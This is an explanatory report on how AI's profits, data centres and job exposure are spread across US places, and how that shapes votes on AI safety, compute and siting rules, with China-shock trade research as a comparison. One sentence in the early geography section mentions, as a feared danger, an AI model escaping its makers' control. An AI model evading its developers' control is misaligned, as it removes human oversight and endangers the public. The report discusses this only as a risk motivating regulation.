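# How the geographic concentration of AI's economic gains affects the politics of AI safety

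## Why the location of AI's gains matters for safety rules

Most of the money from artificial intelligence is made in a few places. The frontier developers, a handful of companies that train the most capable AI models, have their offices and best-paid staff in a small number of metropolitan areas, especially around San Francisco Bay. They train the models elsewhere, in data centres, which house specialised chips and need open land and a great deal of electricity. The workers whose tasks AI may take over live in still other places. Meanwhile, voters elect the legislators who write AI laws by district and by state, and the governments that make international agreements each answer to one country.

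Two American congressional districts show how unevenly AI's gains are spread. The first, California's 11th, covers all of San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading frontier developers, have their headquarters. In November 2026 its voters elected Scott Wiener to the House of Representatives over Connie Chan, a member of the city's governing board (Torrez and Seldon, 2026, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*). Wiener wrote the first major state law on AI safety. *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises an interview after his win in which he backed compulsory testing and audits of AI models, a strong federal regulator and a "kill switch" requirement. "We need to slow this down," he said. Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation and gets much of its money from Anthropic,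 spent more than $3 million to support his campaign.

Amazon has a data centre campus worth more than $11 billion near New Carlisle, in Indiana's 2nd District, and Anthropic trains and runs its models at the campus. To get the campus, the St. Joseph County Council approved one of the most generous local tax abatements in the state, which forgives part of the property tax that Amazon would otherwise owe. Randy Figg, a councilman who voted for the package, told a reporter that he regrets it (Gerber 2026, *Several Indiana cities sour on local tax breaks for data centers*). Before the November election, candidates for the same council spoke against data centres at a public forum (ABC57, *St. Joseph County council candidates speak against data centers*).

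One company's business contributed to an argument about dangerous technology in San Francisco and an argument about tax in Indiana. Neither was a referendum on the company, since San Franciscans had plenty of other reasons to prefer Wiener or Chan, and only one councilman expressed regret. But the two places have very different relationships with the company, and both elect members of the Congress that may write national rules for it.

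People who follow AI safety have begun to ask about geography. AI gains, meaning the profits, share values, wages, tax revenue and construction spending that AI brings to a place, are concentrated in hubs (the metropolitan areas, states and countries with a large share of AI firms, staff and profits). The dangers that most worry safety advocates, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon or escapes its makers' control, would not be confined to those hubs. If legislators follow the economic interests of the places they represent, the geographic distribution of gains and costs should help explain which rules pass, which fail, and what one government can get another to accept.

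### Three kinds of rule

Three kinds of AI rule should be considered separately because they burden different people and places. Public debate tends to treat all restrictions on AI alike.

Safety rules are laws that make frontier developers test, disclose, report or limit dangerous abilities of their models. California's SB 53 is the leading example. Wiener led its passage through the state legislature in 2025, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*. The law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and not punish employees who raise the alarm. Most of the cost falls on a few companies, several of which have their offices within an hour's drive of each other.

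Compute rules govern who may buy, build or use large amounts of compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers need to train and run AI models. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce began to require a licence for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it has rewritten the controls several times since. These controls hurt chip sellers, who lose business, as well as foreign buyers. Domestic AI developers may gain because their foreign rivals have less compute.

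Siting rules are state and local laws on whether, and on what terms, a company may build a data centre. The strictest is a moratorium, a temporary ban on new data centres. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an executive order in 2026 with new conditions for approving data centres, after his Republican opponent had attacked him as too friendly to technology firms. It also mentions pauses on building in New York and in many localities.

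These kinds of rules overlap. SB 53 covers developers based partly on how much computation they used to train their models, although it doesn't limit that amount. Siting rules don't require anyone to test a model, but enough moratoriums on data centers would act as a crude limit on compute, since developers need somewhere to house their chips. With fewer moratoriums, a company that one county turns away can try the next.

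Brookings offers a good explanation for why people mix worries about AI with objections to data centres. Many Americans worry about AI in general, about their jobs and about who controls the technology, but have no obvious way to act on those worries. Technology firms decide when and how to release a model, while a data centre needs a local permit, which neighbours can fight. Opposing the building becomes a way to express opposition to AI. If that is right, some of the anger at zoning meetings is an indirect demand for safety rules. Some of it is surely about electricity bills and water, and nobody can tell from the anger alone how much is about each.

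In Congress, at least, a member's party predicts their view of data centres much better than their view of AI safety rules. Before the November elections, Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every sitting member from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) on five AI topics, using voting records and public statements. The two parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Averages can hide disagreement within a party, and scores based partly on public statements reflect what members want people to hear.

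Places can split in the same way. A resident of St. Joseph County may want a veto over the next data center campus and have no opinion about audits in San Francisco, while a San Franciscan may want the audits but also want some community to host the chips. Interests diverge even within the Bay Area. Dario Amodei, chief executive of San Francisco-based Anthropic, has argued for tight export controls on chips, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia from Santa Clara, has argued against them.

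### From a place to a vote, and from a vote to a negotiation

For geography to shape safety rules, several things have to happen in turn, and the sequence can break at any step.

For location to matter, AI's gains and costs must first fall in identifiable places. Some clearly do, such as wages in San Francisco or a construction site in Indiana. Others are spread widely, since a pension fund in Ohio may hold AI shares and a clerk who loses work to an AI model may live anywhere.

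Residents, firms and officials in those places then have to notice and react, and they may do so early. In Michigan's 7th District, around Lansing, developers had only proposed a series of very large data centres when Will Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the House, made opposing them central to his campaign and called for a moratorium. Sledge (2026), in *Lesson From Lansing*, attributes his success partly to that stance and partly to a national swing to the Democrats. Green (2026), in *Progressive William Lawrence unseats Tom Barrett in Michigan*, notes that Lawrence and the Republican incumbent also fought over the war in Iran. With so many causes, nobody can say how many votes the data centres changed.

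Next, legislators have to respond, and wide but shallow opposition may not be enough to make them. *Here's where Indiana candidates stand on data centers before Election Day* (Cassel, 2026) found that most Indiana voters oppose data centres but few rank them as their top concern, and that candidates in the state split over what to do. Elsewhere the pressure was harder to ignore. *Americans are angry about data centers. Politicians are feeling the pressure* (Coster and Volcovici, 2026) reported in July from Saline Township, a Michigan farming community. By November, Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres had won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026).

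Individual responses must also add up to a majority for safety rules in particular. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that in late September 2026 the only AI measure with a plausible chance in Congress before the elections was a weak bill on how AI affects household electricity costs. Warnings of an existential threat had not moved Congress to act. Local anger over electricity costs had produced a bill, but it did not regulate AI models.

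Finally, domestic politics affects international negotiations. A president who cannot get safety rules through Congress has little to offer in return when asking another country to adopt them. The unevenness also exists between countries, because a few have frontier developers and large amounts of compute, and most have neither. Governments with neither bear the risks of the technology but can do little directly to the companies that create those risks.

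### How American institutions weigh places

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, and a reader from elsewhere needs a few facts about how its laws come about.

A bill must pass both chambers of Congress. The House of Representatives has 435 members, one for each district of roughly 760,000 people, and all of them are elected every two years. States get seats in proportion to population, so California has 52, Indiana nine and Wyoming one. If every member votes, 218 make a majority. Democrats had clinched 247 seats two days after the midterms (the congressional elections halfway through a president's term), according to The Badger Project's *‘A Political Miracle’* (2026), and take control in January 2027. Wiener will be a new member of that majority. Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick*, judges that the majority looks ready to regulate AI comprehensively,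 which would be a first for Congress, but doubts how much a freshman can steer it.

In the Senate, each state elects two members whatever its population, so Wyoming's fewer than 600,000 people have as many senators as California's 39 million. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to agree to end debate before a final vote, so 41 senators can stop a bill that the other 59 support. The 21 least populous states, with about a ninth of the country's people, elect 42 senators. A special budget procedure lets a simple majority pass tax and spending bills, but Senate rules make it hard to use for regulation.

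Each state has two senators regardless of population, so an industry concentrated in a few states has few home-state senators. California has 12% of the votes in the House but 2% in the Senate. A company with offices in three states has six home-state senators. If it also builds data centres in thirty states, it has business in the states of sixty senators, the number needed to end debate on most bills.

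A bill that passes both chambers needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Treaties need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block one. Presidents often avoid that vote by making executive agreements, which a successor can usually drop.

The states and Congress also divide power over AI. States have a general power to legislate for their own territory and leave most land decisions to counties and towns, so siting rules are largely state and local. Congress controls foreign trade, so export controls are national. Both can make safety rules. A state may regulate companies that do business there, but Congress may pass a federal override (also called preemption), which cancels or blocks state laws on the same subject. National politicians have been fighting since 2025 over whether to do this to state AI laws. Wiener opposes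 a broad override, arguing that states serve as laboratories for policy.

### The simple prediction

Legislators from AI hubs might be expected to resist safety rules, and legislators from elsewhere to support them. The reasoning can be put in a simple model. Let *p* be a district's share of the national population and *g* its share of AI gains. Suppose a safety rule costs the industry *C*, which falls on districts in proportion to their gains, and prevents expected harm worth *H* that would have fallen equally on everyone. The district benefits on net if *pH* > *gC*, or equivalently if *g/p* < *H/C*.

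In a hypothetical example, a safety rule costs $10 billion, divided among House districts in proportion to their AI gains, and prevents $20 billion of expected harm, divided in proportion to population. Any district with less than twice its population's share of the gains should then favour the rule. If one hub district has a tenth of all the gains, it pays $1 billion and receives about $46 million of protection, a net loss of about $950 million. If the other 434 districts split the remaining $9 billion evenly, each pays about $21 million for the same protection and comes out about $25 million ahead. On these numbers, the rule should pass the House by 434 votes to one.

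Congress has passed no such law, so the model leaves something out. One possible omission is the difference in stakes per person. A gain of $25 million per district is about $33 per person, too little for most people to write a letter about, while the hub stands to lose more than $1,200 per person and its companies know they would be among the losers. The model may also be wrong to assume that a district's gains are easy to locate. New Carlisle has a share in AI's construction spending and would need a larger *g* than most farming country, yet its politics have turned against the industry. The model further assumes that people outside the hubs believe in *H*, the harm that a safety rule would prevent, and connect it with how their representative votes.

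The prediction also fits poorly where *g/p* is high. San Francisco's district, which has perhaps the highest *g/p* in the country, has just elected Wiener, the author of a safety law, and a good part of the money behind him came from a company the law regulates. Ro Khanna, whose bill for a federal AI regulator Wiener cites as a model, represents part of Silicon Valley. Two politicians from one region are weak evidence, especially since the region leans heavily Democratic, but under the simple account they should be among the most resistant to safety rules.

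A fair test of this prediction needs recorded votes from legislators in many districts. Research on trade and climate policy has such votes, and state legislatures and Congress have begun to hold them on AI. If the prediction is right, legislators from districts with a larger share of AI's gains should be more likely to oppose safety rules, even when compared with members of their own party.

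## Where AI's profits, data centres and job losses fall within the United States

A district's share of AI gains, *g* in the simple model, covers several kinds of gain, each distributed differently. Ownership of the leading AI companies and the best-paid AI jobs are mostly around San Francisco Bay. Data centres bring construction contracts and property tax, and companies are building or planning them in more than half of congressional districts. Potential job losses are spread differently again. Today's AI is best at office work, and the counties with the most office work include the AI hubs.

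### Firms, staff and share wealth

Official employment statistics have no category for AI work, so researchers usually locate it by counting job advertisements. Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025) found that the Bay Area, meaning the adjoining metropolitan areas of San Francisco and San Jose, had 13% of all US postings for AI jobs. It has only about 2.7% of the jobs in the country's metropolitan areas. Economists measure this kind of imbalance with a location quotient, which divides a place's share of one activity by its share of all employment:

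location quotient = 13% ÷ 2.7% ≈ 4.8

A place whose share of AI postings equals its share of jobs scores 1. The ratio *g/p* in the simple model is the same kind of measure, but uses gains instead of postings and population instead of jobs. Site Selection, a magazine on where companies locate, reports, citing the Brookings study, that the top 30 metros had 67% of AI postings. The 30 most populous metros house about 45% of Americans, so if the two groups are roughly the same, their combined score is about 1.5. The Bay Area is far ahead of the other metros.

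Bay Area Metro's *Bay Area leads AI careers* reports a newer figure for San Jose alone, from a study by CoworkingCafe, a commercial site that lists shared offices. The study put AI work there at more than six times the national average. CoworkingCafe used its own definitions and covered only one of the two metros, so the difference between this figure and the earlier 4.8 is not evidence of a trend.

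Job postings also mix jobs that use AI with jobs that build it. More than half of the postings that asked for AI skills in 2024 were outside IT and computer science, according to CBS News. A hospital's posting for a marketing assistant who can use a chatbot counts the same as a frontier developer's posting for a researcher. The 13% therefore probably understates the Bay Area's share of the people who build the most capable models.

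Venture capital, which investment funds give young companies in return for shares, is far more concentrated than hiring. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly count by a data company and the industry's trade association, reports that Bay Area companies raised $98.6 billion between April and June 2026. That was 69% of the national total of about $144 billion, from 21% of the deals. These figures cover every industry, but AI companies received 86% of all venture money in the first half of the year. The bank MUFG's newsletter *The AI Weekly* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy BCG that over 70% of North American AI venture funding goes to the Bay Area.

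Without the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in that quarter, the Bay Area's share drops from 69% to 43%. Annual figures are steadier. California took roughly 60% of US venture capital in 2025, according to the trade association NVCA (2026). Funding totals also overstate how much money stays in the region, because frontier developers spend much of what they raise on compute, some of it in places like New Carlisle.

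Ownership is the most geographically concentrated measure. *Venture Monitor* lists 15 of the most valuable start-ups that were still private at the end of June. The ten with headquarters in the Bay Area make up 94% of the group's combined value. Anthropic and OpenAI alone make up 73%.

| Measure | Bay Area's share |
|---|---|
| Jobs in all metropolitan areas | about 2.7% |
| Postings for AI jobs, 2025 (Brookings) | 13% |
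| Venture deals, April to June 2026 (PitchBook-NVCA) | 21% |
| Venture money, April to June 2026 (PitchBook-NVCA) | 69% |
| Value of 15 leading private start-ups, June 2026 (PitchBook-NVCA) | 94% |

Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 turned some of that paper value into publicly traded shares. The company priced them at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Ortutay, 2026). The shareholders are scattered, because venture funds invest for pension schemes and universities around the world, and anyone with a brokerage account can now buy in. Employees' holdings, by contrast, stay close to the office. In June, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list, *Anthropic and OpenAI are going public* (Bowers, 2026) estimated that nearly 1,300 San Franciscans were about to become multi-millionaires.

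Housing gives some idea of that money's local effects. La Vie Zine's *AI wealth is already changing San Francisco's housing market* (2026) describes an analysis by the property site Realtor.com of San Francisco, San Mateo and Santa Clara counties, where AI companies cluster. The median down payment there is now 25% of the price, up from 20% to 21% in 2020 to 2022. In nearby counties with fewer AI employers, it stayed at 20%. On the region's median home, priced at $1.33 million, the extra five percentage points add more than $60,000 to the down payment. Asking rents in San Francisco rose 6.3% in the year to October, while rents nationally were nearly flat.

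These figures don't show the flotation's effect, because down payments began rising before 2023 and the rent data end a month before trading started. KQED's *Real Estate, Climate and Wild Parties?*, written before the listing, expected it to widen the gap between the Bay Area and the rest of the country. If it does, the main effect of AI's gains on a San Francisco restaurant worker who rents will be higher rent. Most residents of an AI hub are neither shareholders nor engineers, which may be one reason San Francisco could elect the author of a safety law.

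### Why the best jobs stay together

AI jobs remain clustered, even though high housing prices ought to drive companies away and a frontier developer could in principle hire anywhere with an airport. Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue to cluster* explains why.

The labour market is the simplest reason AI companies cluster. Specialists accept San Francisco's high rents because they can change employers there without moving house, and employers who need them have to open an office nearby. Engineers who change jobs also take their know-how with them, and people who meet often learn what other teams have tried. Brookings also notes that digital markets tend to reward the largest firms, which then grow where they already are.

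Venture capital also draws companies to the Bay Area. PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) found that the region had received half of all commitments to US venture funds over the past decade, and that smaller markets without local capital struggle to keep their best companies. A founder in Ohio may therefore move to California just to raise money.

These forces are hard to reverse. Brookings cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his team showing that most disruptive technologies of the past 20 years stayed highly concentrated in the places that pioneered them. The cost of training large AI models also encourages concentration, since few companies outside the established hubs can pay it.

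### The case that the gains are spreading

The evidence that AI activity is spreading to more places comes mostly from jobs that use AI and from small companies. Brookings sorted 195 metro areas into six tiers by their AI talent, research and business use. Only San Francisco and San Jose made the top tier, but 28 others did well on all three measures, and Brookings saw activity beginning to spread modestly beyond the old centres.

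AI work is reaching more states, but not most of the places within them. In December 2025, employers in Georgia asked for AI skills in 2.93% of job postings, close to the national average of 3%, according to the Atlanta Fed's *The Geography of AI Demand in the Southeast* (2026). Within the south-eastern states, though, demand was concentrated in and around the big metropolitan corridors, and many rural counties had little.

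Venture deals are also spread more widely than venture money. In the spring quarter of 2026, 35% of the country's venture deals but 9% of the money went to companies outside the ten metros that *Venture Monitor* lists separately. *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge* (Robbins, 2026) reports that newer investment firms recently closed more funds in New York than in the Bay Area for the first time in 20 years. Seattle-area start-ups raised a record $3.5 billion in the third quarter while national funding fell 40%, but *Rocket fuel* (Bishop, 2026) attributes the record to three big rounds. Two of those went to Stoke Space, which builds rockets, and Helion, which works on fusion power, so the record is weak evidence about AI investment.

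A better counterexample is xAI, Elon Musk's frontier developer. Early in 2026 it merged with his rocket company SpaceX, which is based in Texas and has since gone public at a value of $1.7 trillion. Texas's senators therefore represent the home state of a frontier developer's parent company. The other owners and leaders of American frontier AI are still overwhelmingly on the West Coast, and laws such as SB 53 apply to their companies regardless of how many businesses in states such as Georgia use their products.

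### Data centres

Data centres are much more widely spread than headquarters. POLITICO matched the entries in a commercial directory to congressional districts and published the counts in June 2026. Business Insider's *The Data Center Boom Is Colliding With the Midterms* (2026) lists them in full. More than 2,500 data centres were operating in 373 of the 435 districts. Companies were planning or building about 1,500 more in 232 districts, which the two parties held in nearly equal numbers. More than one American in three lives within five miles of a working data centre.

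On paper, then, more than enough House members to pass a bill have a project of this kind coming to their districts. Before the midterms, *Most battleground House races have data centers on the way* (Allen and Baustin, 2026) found that 40 of the 69 competitive districts had at least one data centre planned or under construction.

These counts probably overstate how evenly AI's compute is spread. The directory relies on what operators choose to submit, and it counts a modest building that hosts a few companies' servers the same as a site full of AI chips. Hyperscale facilities, the very large ones that the main technology companies own, use the most power but are a small part of the existing stock. Those in development would increase their number by 74%.

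The counts also vary widely between districts. Zach Nunn's district in Iowa had 33 data centres operating and 31 on the way, while Michigan's 7th, where Will Lawrence campaigned against them, had six of each. Virginia, Texas and California have the most data centres. *AI Data Centers Top of Mind for Voters as Midterms Approach* (Lord, 2026) lists 711 in Virginia, including those planned or under construction. If Lord and POLITICO counted the same way, that is more than a sixth of the national total, in a state with about 2.6% of the US population.

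A data centre brings a district more jobs during construction, which lasts a few years, than it does afterwards. When Louisiana announced in December 2024 that Meta would build one in Richland Parish, a rural part of the state's north-east, it put the investment at $10 billion, the construction workforce at 5,000 at its peak and the permanent staff at 500 or more. On those figures, Meta would invest about $20 million for each permanent job. The company has since enlarged its plans.

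A data centre's property tax can matter more to a county than its jobs. If a county taxes property at 1% of its value each year, a billion dollars of taxable buildings and equipment yields $10 million a year, or $200,000 for each of those 50 permanent workers. A workforce that small also adds few children to the schools. Chris Clark, who heads Georgia's chamber of commerce, makes this argument in OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular — and could be a tipping point* (2026). He expects a project in his own county to bring in more property tax than all the county's residents combined.

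Governments also give away that revenue to attract projects. Georgia exempts data centres' computing equipment from its 4% sales tax, so it forgoes $40 million on every billion dollars of servers, which operators must replace every few years. North Carolina exempts the electricity data centres use. Property tax receipts also shrink as chips lose value, unless the operator keeps buying new ones. After an abatement like the one in St. Joseph County, a host community may be left with the construction boom, a few dozen permanent jobs per billion dollars invested and a fraction of the tax. A data centre can therefore bring a district a large share of AI investment but a small share of AI's gains, which helps to explain why residents often oppose projects that appear to benefit them.

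### Exposure to job loss

Researchers can estimate where AI might replace workers, but so far they have mostly measured exposure, meaning how much of a place's work AI could affect. An exposed worker may lose their job, do it faster or notice little change.

Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026), in *The political geography of AI exposure*, scored counties' exposure to AI using Anthropic's data on how people use its model Claude. They scored each occupation, counting tasks that Claude completes with little human input twice as heavily as tasks that a person and Claude do together, then averaged the scores over each county's mix of jobs. Programming, marketing and similar office work ranked high. The most exposed counties include New York County (Manhattan), San Francisco, Santa Clara, Boulder in Colorado and King County around Seattle. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in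 the 2024 presidential election, and those 62 hold three quarters of the group's population.

According to the paper, the link with party comes from the jobs people do and proves nothing about AI's effect on votes. Programmers are heavy users of Claude, so a score built on Claude's use may overstate the exposure of places with many programmers. Even so, other measures produce a broadly similar map. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site Indeed, calculated the share of skills in a typical local job posting that AI could transform, across 386 metros. Places with a lot of hands-on work scored low. High scorers included Huntsville, Alabama, and Lexington Park, Maryland, two smaller places that depend on military engineering.

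*Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, published in 2026 by Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University, projects job losses from AI. Its middle estimate is that AI puts 9.3 million American jobs, about 6% of the total, at risk over two to five years, with a range from 2.7 million to 19.5 million. Silicon Valley has the highest projected rate of job loss of any major metro, and university towns such as Durham, Madison and Ann Arbor are among the 25 cities most at risk. The projection leaves out jobs that AI creates, so it overstates net losses in places where AI companies are hiring. By this estimate, the Bay Area would have some of the largest losses as well as the largest gains, whereas the simple model includes only its gains.

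Measured by number of people, job losses look far less concentrated. Digital Planet expects four in ten of them in California, Texas, New York, Florida and Illinois, which have about 37% of the population. State exposure scores in the county study also vary fairly little, from 10% or 11% in states such as Mississippi and Wyoming to between 13% and 17% in Massachusetts, New York and California. Every state has office work, and no state has a figure close to the Bay Area's 4.8.

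The strongest evidence of job losses so far concerns young workers. Digital Planet cites a 2025 study, "Canaries in the Coal Mine", by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University. *No Widespread Displacement*, their August 2026 paper, reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% below that of their peers, but found no comparable loss of jobs overall. This gap is between occupations, and it may be hard to see on a map. For example, a graduate who cannot find a first programming job in San Jose may move back in with parents in Fresno and not appear in any count of layoffs.

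The most exposed places are probably not the ones that would cope worst. A programmer in Santa Clara County who loses a job is likely to have savings and other employers within driving distance. Digital Planet's list of the most exposed occupations also includes medical records specialists and court reporters, who work in every part of the country, often for the only hospital or courthouse in town. They would have fewer ways to recover from losing a job, but their losses would barely affect a ranking of metropolitan areas.

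Factory job losses were concentrated in very different places. The United States lost almost six million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2010, and the hardest-hit places were often smaller cities and counties in the Midwest and the South where one industry, such as furniture or textiles, employed much of the town. When a plant closed, shops closed too and the tax base shrank, and many workers had no degree and no similar employer nearby. Workers exposed to AI are on average better educated and better paid, and they live in larger, more varied economies that can absorb many layoffs.

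Midwestern factory towns are also in states that decide presidential elections, whereas much of the AI-exposed workforce is in Democratic strongholds, where a few thousand angry voters rarely change who wins. The exceptions are Arizona and Georgia, swing states that are among the 15 states most exposed to AI. Nevada, also a swing state, has the lowest exposure score in the country, so a candidate campaigning on AI and jobs would probably find a more receptive audience in Phoenix or Atlanta than in Las Vegas.

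## How trade shocks changed elections and votes in Congress

Economic shocks that hit some places much harder than others have changed American politics before. The best-studied is the China shock, the rapid rise in US imports from China that began in the 1990s. China's share of world manufacturing exports grew from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010, and American towns that made the same goods lost plants, jobs and tax revenue. Because the losses were uneven, researchers can compare how voters and legislators acted in places that lost the most and places that lost little. AI has not yet caused job losses on that scale, so the trade research is the closest thing to a test of how local losses affect Congress.

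### Measuring a place's exposure

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, measured exposure in two steps. They first calculated how much import competition had grown in each industry, by dividing the growth in US imports from China by the size of the American market for that industry's goods (what US factories shipped, plus imports, minus exports). Then they added up those figures for each place, weighting every industry by its share of local jobs before the surge:

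exposure = s₁P₁ + s₂P₂ + … + sₙPₙ

Here s₁ is industry 1's initial share of a place's jobs, P₁ is the rise in import competition in that industry, and the sum runs over all n industries.

Suppose Americans buy $20 billion of furniture and $400 billion of processed food a year, and annual imports of each from China grow by $2 billion. Import competition rises by 10 percentage points in furniture and by half a point in food. In one town, 10% of jobs are in furniture and 2% in food processing, so its exposure is 0.10 × 10 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 1.01 points. In another town, 2% of jobs are in furniture and 10% in food processing, so its exposure is 0.02 × 10 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.25 points. The first town is about four times as exposed, although both have 12% of their jobs in these two industries.

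Autor and colleagues relied on this kind of difference. They held constant manufacturing's share of local employment, so their results mostly compare places whose factories made different things. The places were commuting zones, which are groups of neighbouring counties that share a labour market. They matched these zones to congressional districts by population.

Imports from China can also grow because American demand rises. In a housing boom, Americans buy more furniture from both Chinese and American factories, so imports rise while local factories are hiring. A comparison based on raw import growth would then make Chinese competition look less harmful than it was.

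The remedy is an instrument, a stand-in variable that tracks the part of exposure researchers care about and leaves out the rest. Autor and colleagues used the growth of Chinese imports in eight other rich countries (Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland). An American housing boom has little effect on how much Chinese furniture Danes buy, but a Chinese factory that cuts its prices or improves its products will sell more in both countries. China gained ground in much the same industries everywhere, and the correlation with the American pattern ranged from 0.55 for Switzerland to 0.96 for Australia. The instrument also uses local job figures from ten years earlier, in case firms had already begun to adjust. It could still mislead if demand for some goods shifted in all nine countries at once, for reasons that also affected American workers.

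### Who won in the exposed districts

Most of the results compare a place at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. The gap in exposure between them is 0.49 points, while the average rise between 2002 and 2010 was 0.71 points.

| Outcome | Extra change in the more exposed place |
|---|---|
| Fox News's share of cable news viewing, 2004–2012 | about 5 percentage points |
| Turnout among registered voters, 2002–2010 | 2.6 percentage points |
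| Donations from the most liberal donors, 2002–2010 | about 35% |
| Donations from the most conservative donors, 2002–2010 | about 23% |
| Chance of electing a Republican to the House, 2002–2010 | 11.8 percentage points |
| Chance of electing a conservative Republican, 2002–2016 | 13.2 percentage points |

People in exposed places switched from CNN and MSNBC to Fox, but did not watch more cable news in total. Campaign money moved towards both ends of the political spectrum. Donations from moderates rose less, and that rise could be due to chance.

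Republicans became more likely to win House seats in trade-exposed districts, although their share of the vote there barely changed. Autor and colleagues suggest that Republicans gained votes in competitive districts, while Democrats gained them in districts that were already safe for either party, where the extra votes didn't change who won. The estimates for each type of district are imprecise, so this explanation is plausible but not firmly established.

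Trade exposure hurt moderate Democrats the most. Over 2002–2016, their chances of winning fell by about 86% as much as conservative Republicans' chances rose. In counties with a non-Hispanic white majority, exposure helped conservative Republicans. In other counties, it raised a liberal Democrat's chance of winning by 21.5 percentage points and lowered a moderate Democrat's by almost as much, so the party's total chance barely changed. Republicans gained overall because 370 of the 432 districts in the study had white majorities.

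Autor and colleagues offer two explanations for why the same trade shock pushed voters in opposite directions, but they cannot separate the two. One is that trade losses shrink local tax revenue and increase claims on public benefits, so groups may compete for what is left and turn to politicians they trust to defend their share. The other is that hardship may make people identify more strongly with a racial or social group, which politicians can then exploit.

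They describe their evidence as "strong though not definitive". The caution is fair, because several of the main estimates only just pass the usual tests of statistical significance and some fall slightly short. They also warn that splitting the data by race raises the risk of false positives.

Researchers also disagree about whether the shock was big enough to have these political effects. Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* argues that the shock's economic and social damage shaped voters' preferences and election results across the country. AEI's *You Autor Know* compares two hypothetical areas, each with 200,000 working-age people and 20,000 factory workers, one near the top of the exposure ranking and one near the bottom. On the economists' own earlier estimates, the heavily exposed area would have had about 2,700 fewer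 factory workers by 2007. That is 1.35% of its working-age population, which seems too few people to remake a region's politics by themselves.

However, even a small shift in votes can decide a close election. Higher exposure in some counties than in others added only about one point to the Republican presidential candidate's vote share. Yet Autor and colleagues calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan, and therefore the presidency, in 2016 if the China shock had been half as large. They assumed that the shock affected the election only through local vote shares.

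### Legislators who changed their votes and kept their seats

Feigenbaum and Hall (2015), in *How legislators respond to localized economic shocks*, studied the same shock in the House from 1990 to 2010 and found no effect on who held the seats. Incumbents from harder-hit districts won re-election as often as before and faced no more challengers in their party's primaries. They did vote in a more protectionist direction on trade bills, but their voting on all other bills did not change.

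According to Autor and colleagues' summary, the shift toward protectionist votes was about twice as large in competitive districts as in safe ones, and similar in safe Democratic and safe Republican seats. Feigenbaum and Hall conclude that incumbents avoided electoral punishment by voting for protection. If so, the lack of electoral damage is a sign that the pressure on incumbents changed how they voted.

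The two studies are more compatible than their main findings suggest. Autor and colleagues also found that exposure did not change which party won House seats before 2010. The effect appeared in the 2010 midterms, which brought many Republicans from the anti-tax Tea Party movement into Congress, and persisted through 2016. Feigenbaum and Hall's electoral evidence ends with the Congress elected in 2008. They also studied how members voted, whereas Autor and colleagues studied who replaced them. Together, the findings suggest that incumbents adapted and kept their seats for most of a decade, and that exposed districts began to elect more conservative members in 2010.

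*Did Trade Liberalization with China Influence US Elections?* (Che, Lu and colleagues, 2021) compares counties from the 1990s onwards. Until 2000, Congress had to approve China's access to low American tariffs every year. These tariffs averaged 4%, and without approval they would have risen to an average of 34%. Congress made the low rates permanent in October 2000. Over the following decade, counties more exposed to this change moved towards the Democrats. The Democratic share of the House vote rose by 2.2 percentage points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. This gain peaked in 2008 and had disappeared by 2016.

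The timing matches how the parties voted in Congress. Che and colleagues compared Democrats and Republicans who had narrowly won their seats and found that, in the early 2000s, the Democrats were much more likely to vote to restrict trade. From 2012 to 2016, the Republicans were about as likely to do so, or more likely, although the estimates for those years are less precise. Voters in places exposed to trade shocks seem to have moved towards whichever party offered protection. The same could happen with AI. The party that first took up complaints about local losses would have a better chance of gaining votes.

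### How much a district counts against ideology

Members of Congress might neglect local losses because they don't foresee them or because they don't care enough about them. In *Did U.S. Politicians Expect the China Shock?* (2020), Bombardini, Li and Trebbi tried to distinguish between these explanations using the House's repeated votes on China's trade status between 1990 and 2001.

Nobody recorded what losses members of Congress expected. If researchers assume that members foresaw the losses perfectly when they did not, they will mistake every forecasting error for indifference and underestimate the weight members gave to their constituents. Bombardini and colleagues used a method that requires knowing only part of the information each member had.

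They found that members knew a good deal about the coming shock. In every year they studied, members could have had enough information to predict at least 55% of its variation across districts. But local losses had a modest effect on votes. Moving from a lightly to a heavily exposed district (the 25th to the 75th percentile) lowered the chance of a vote in China's favour by about 4 percentage points, while an equivalent move in ideology changed it by 15 to 20 points. In simulations, giving members perfect information hardly changed overall support, but making them care more about local losses caused the pro-China legislation to fail.

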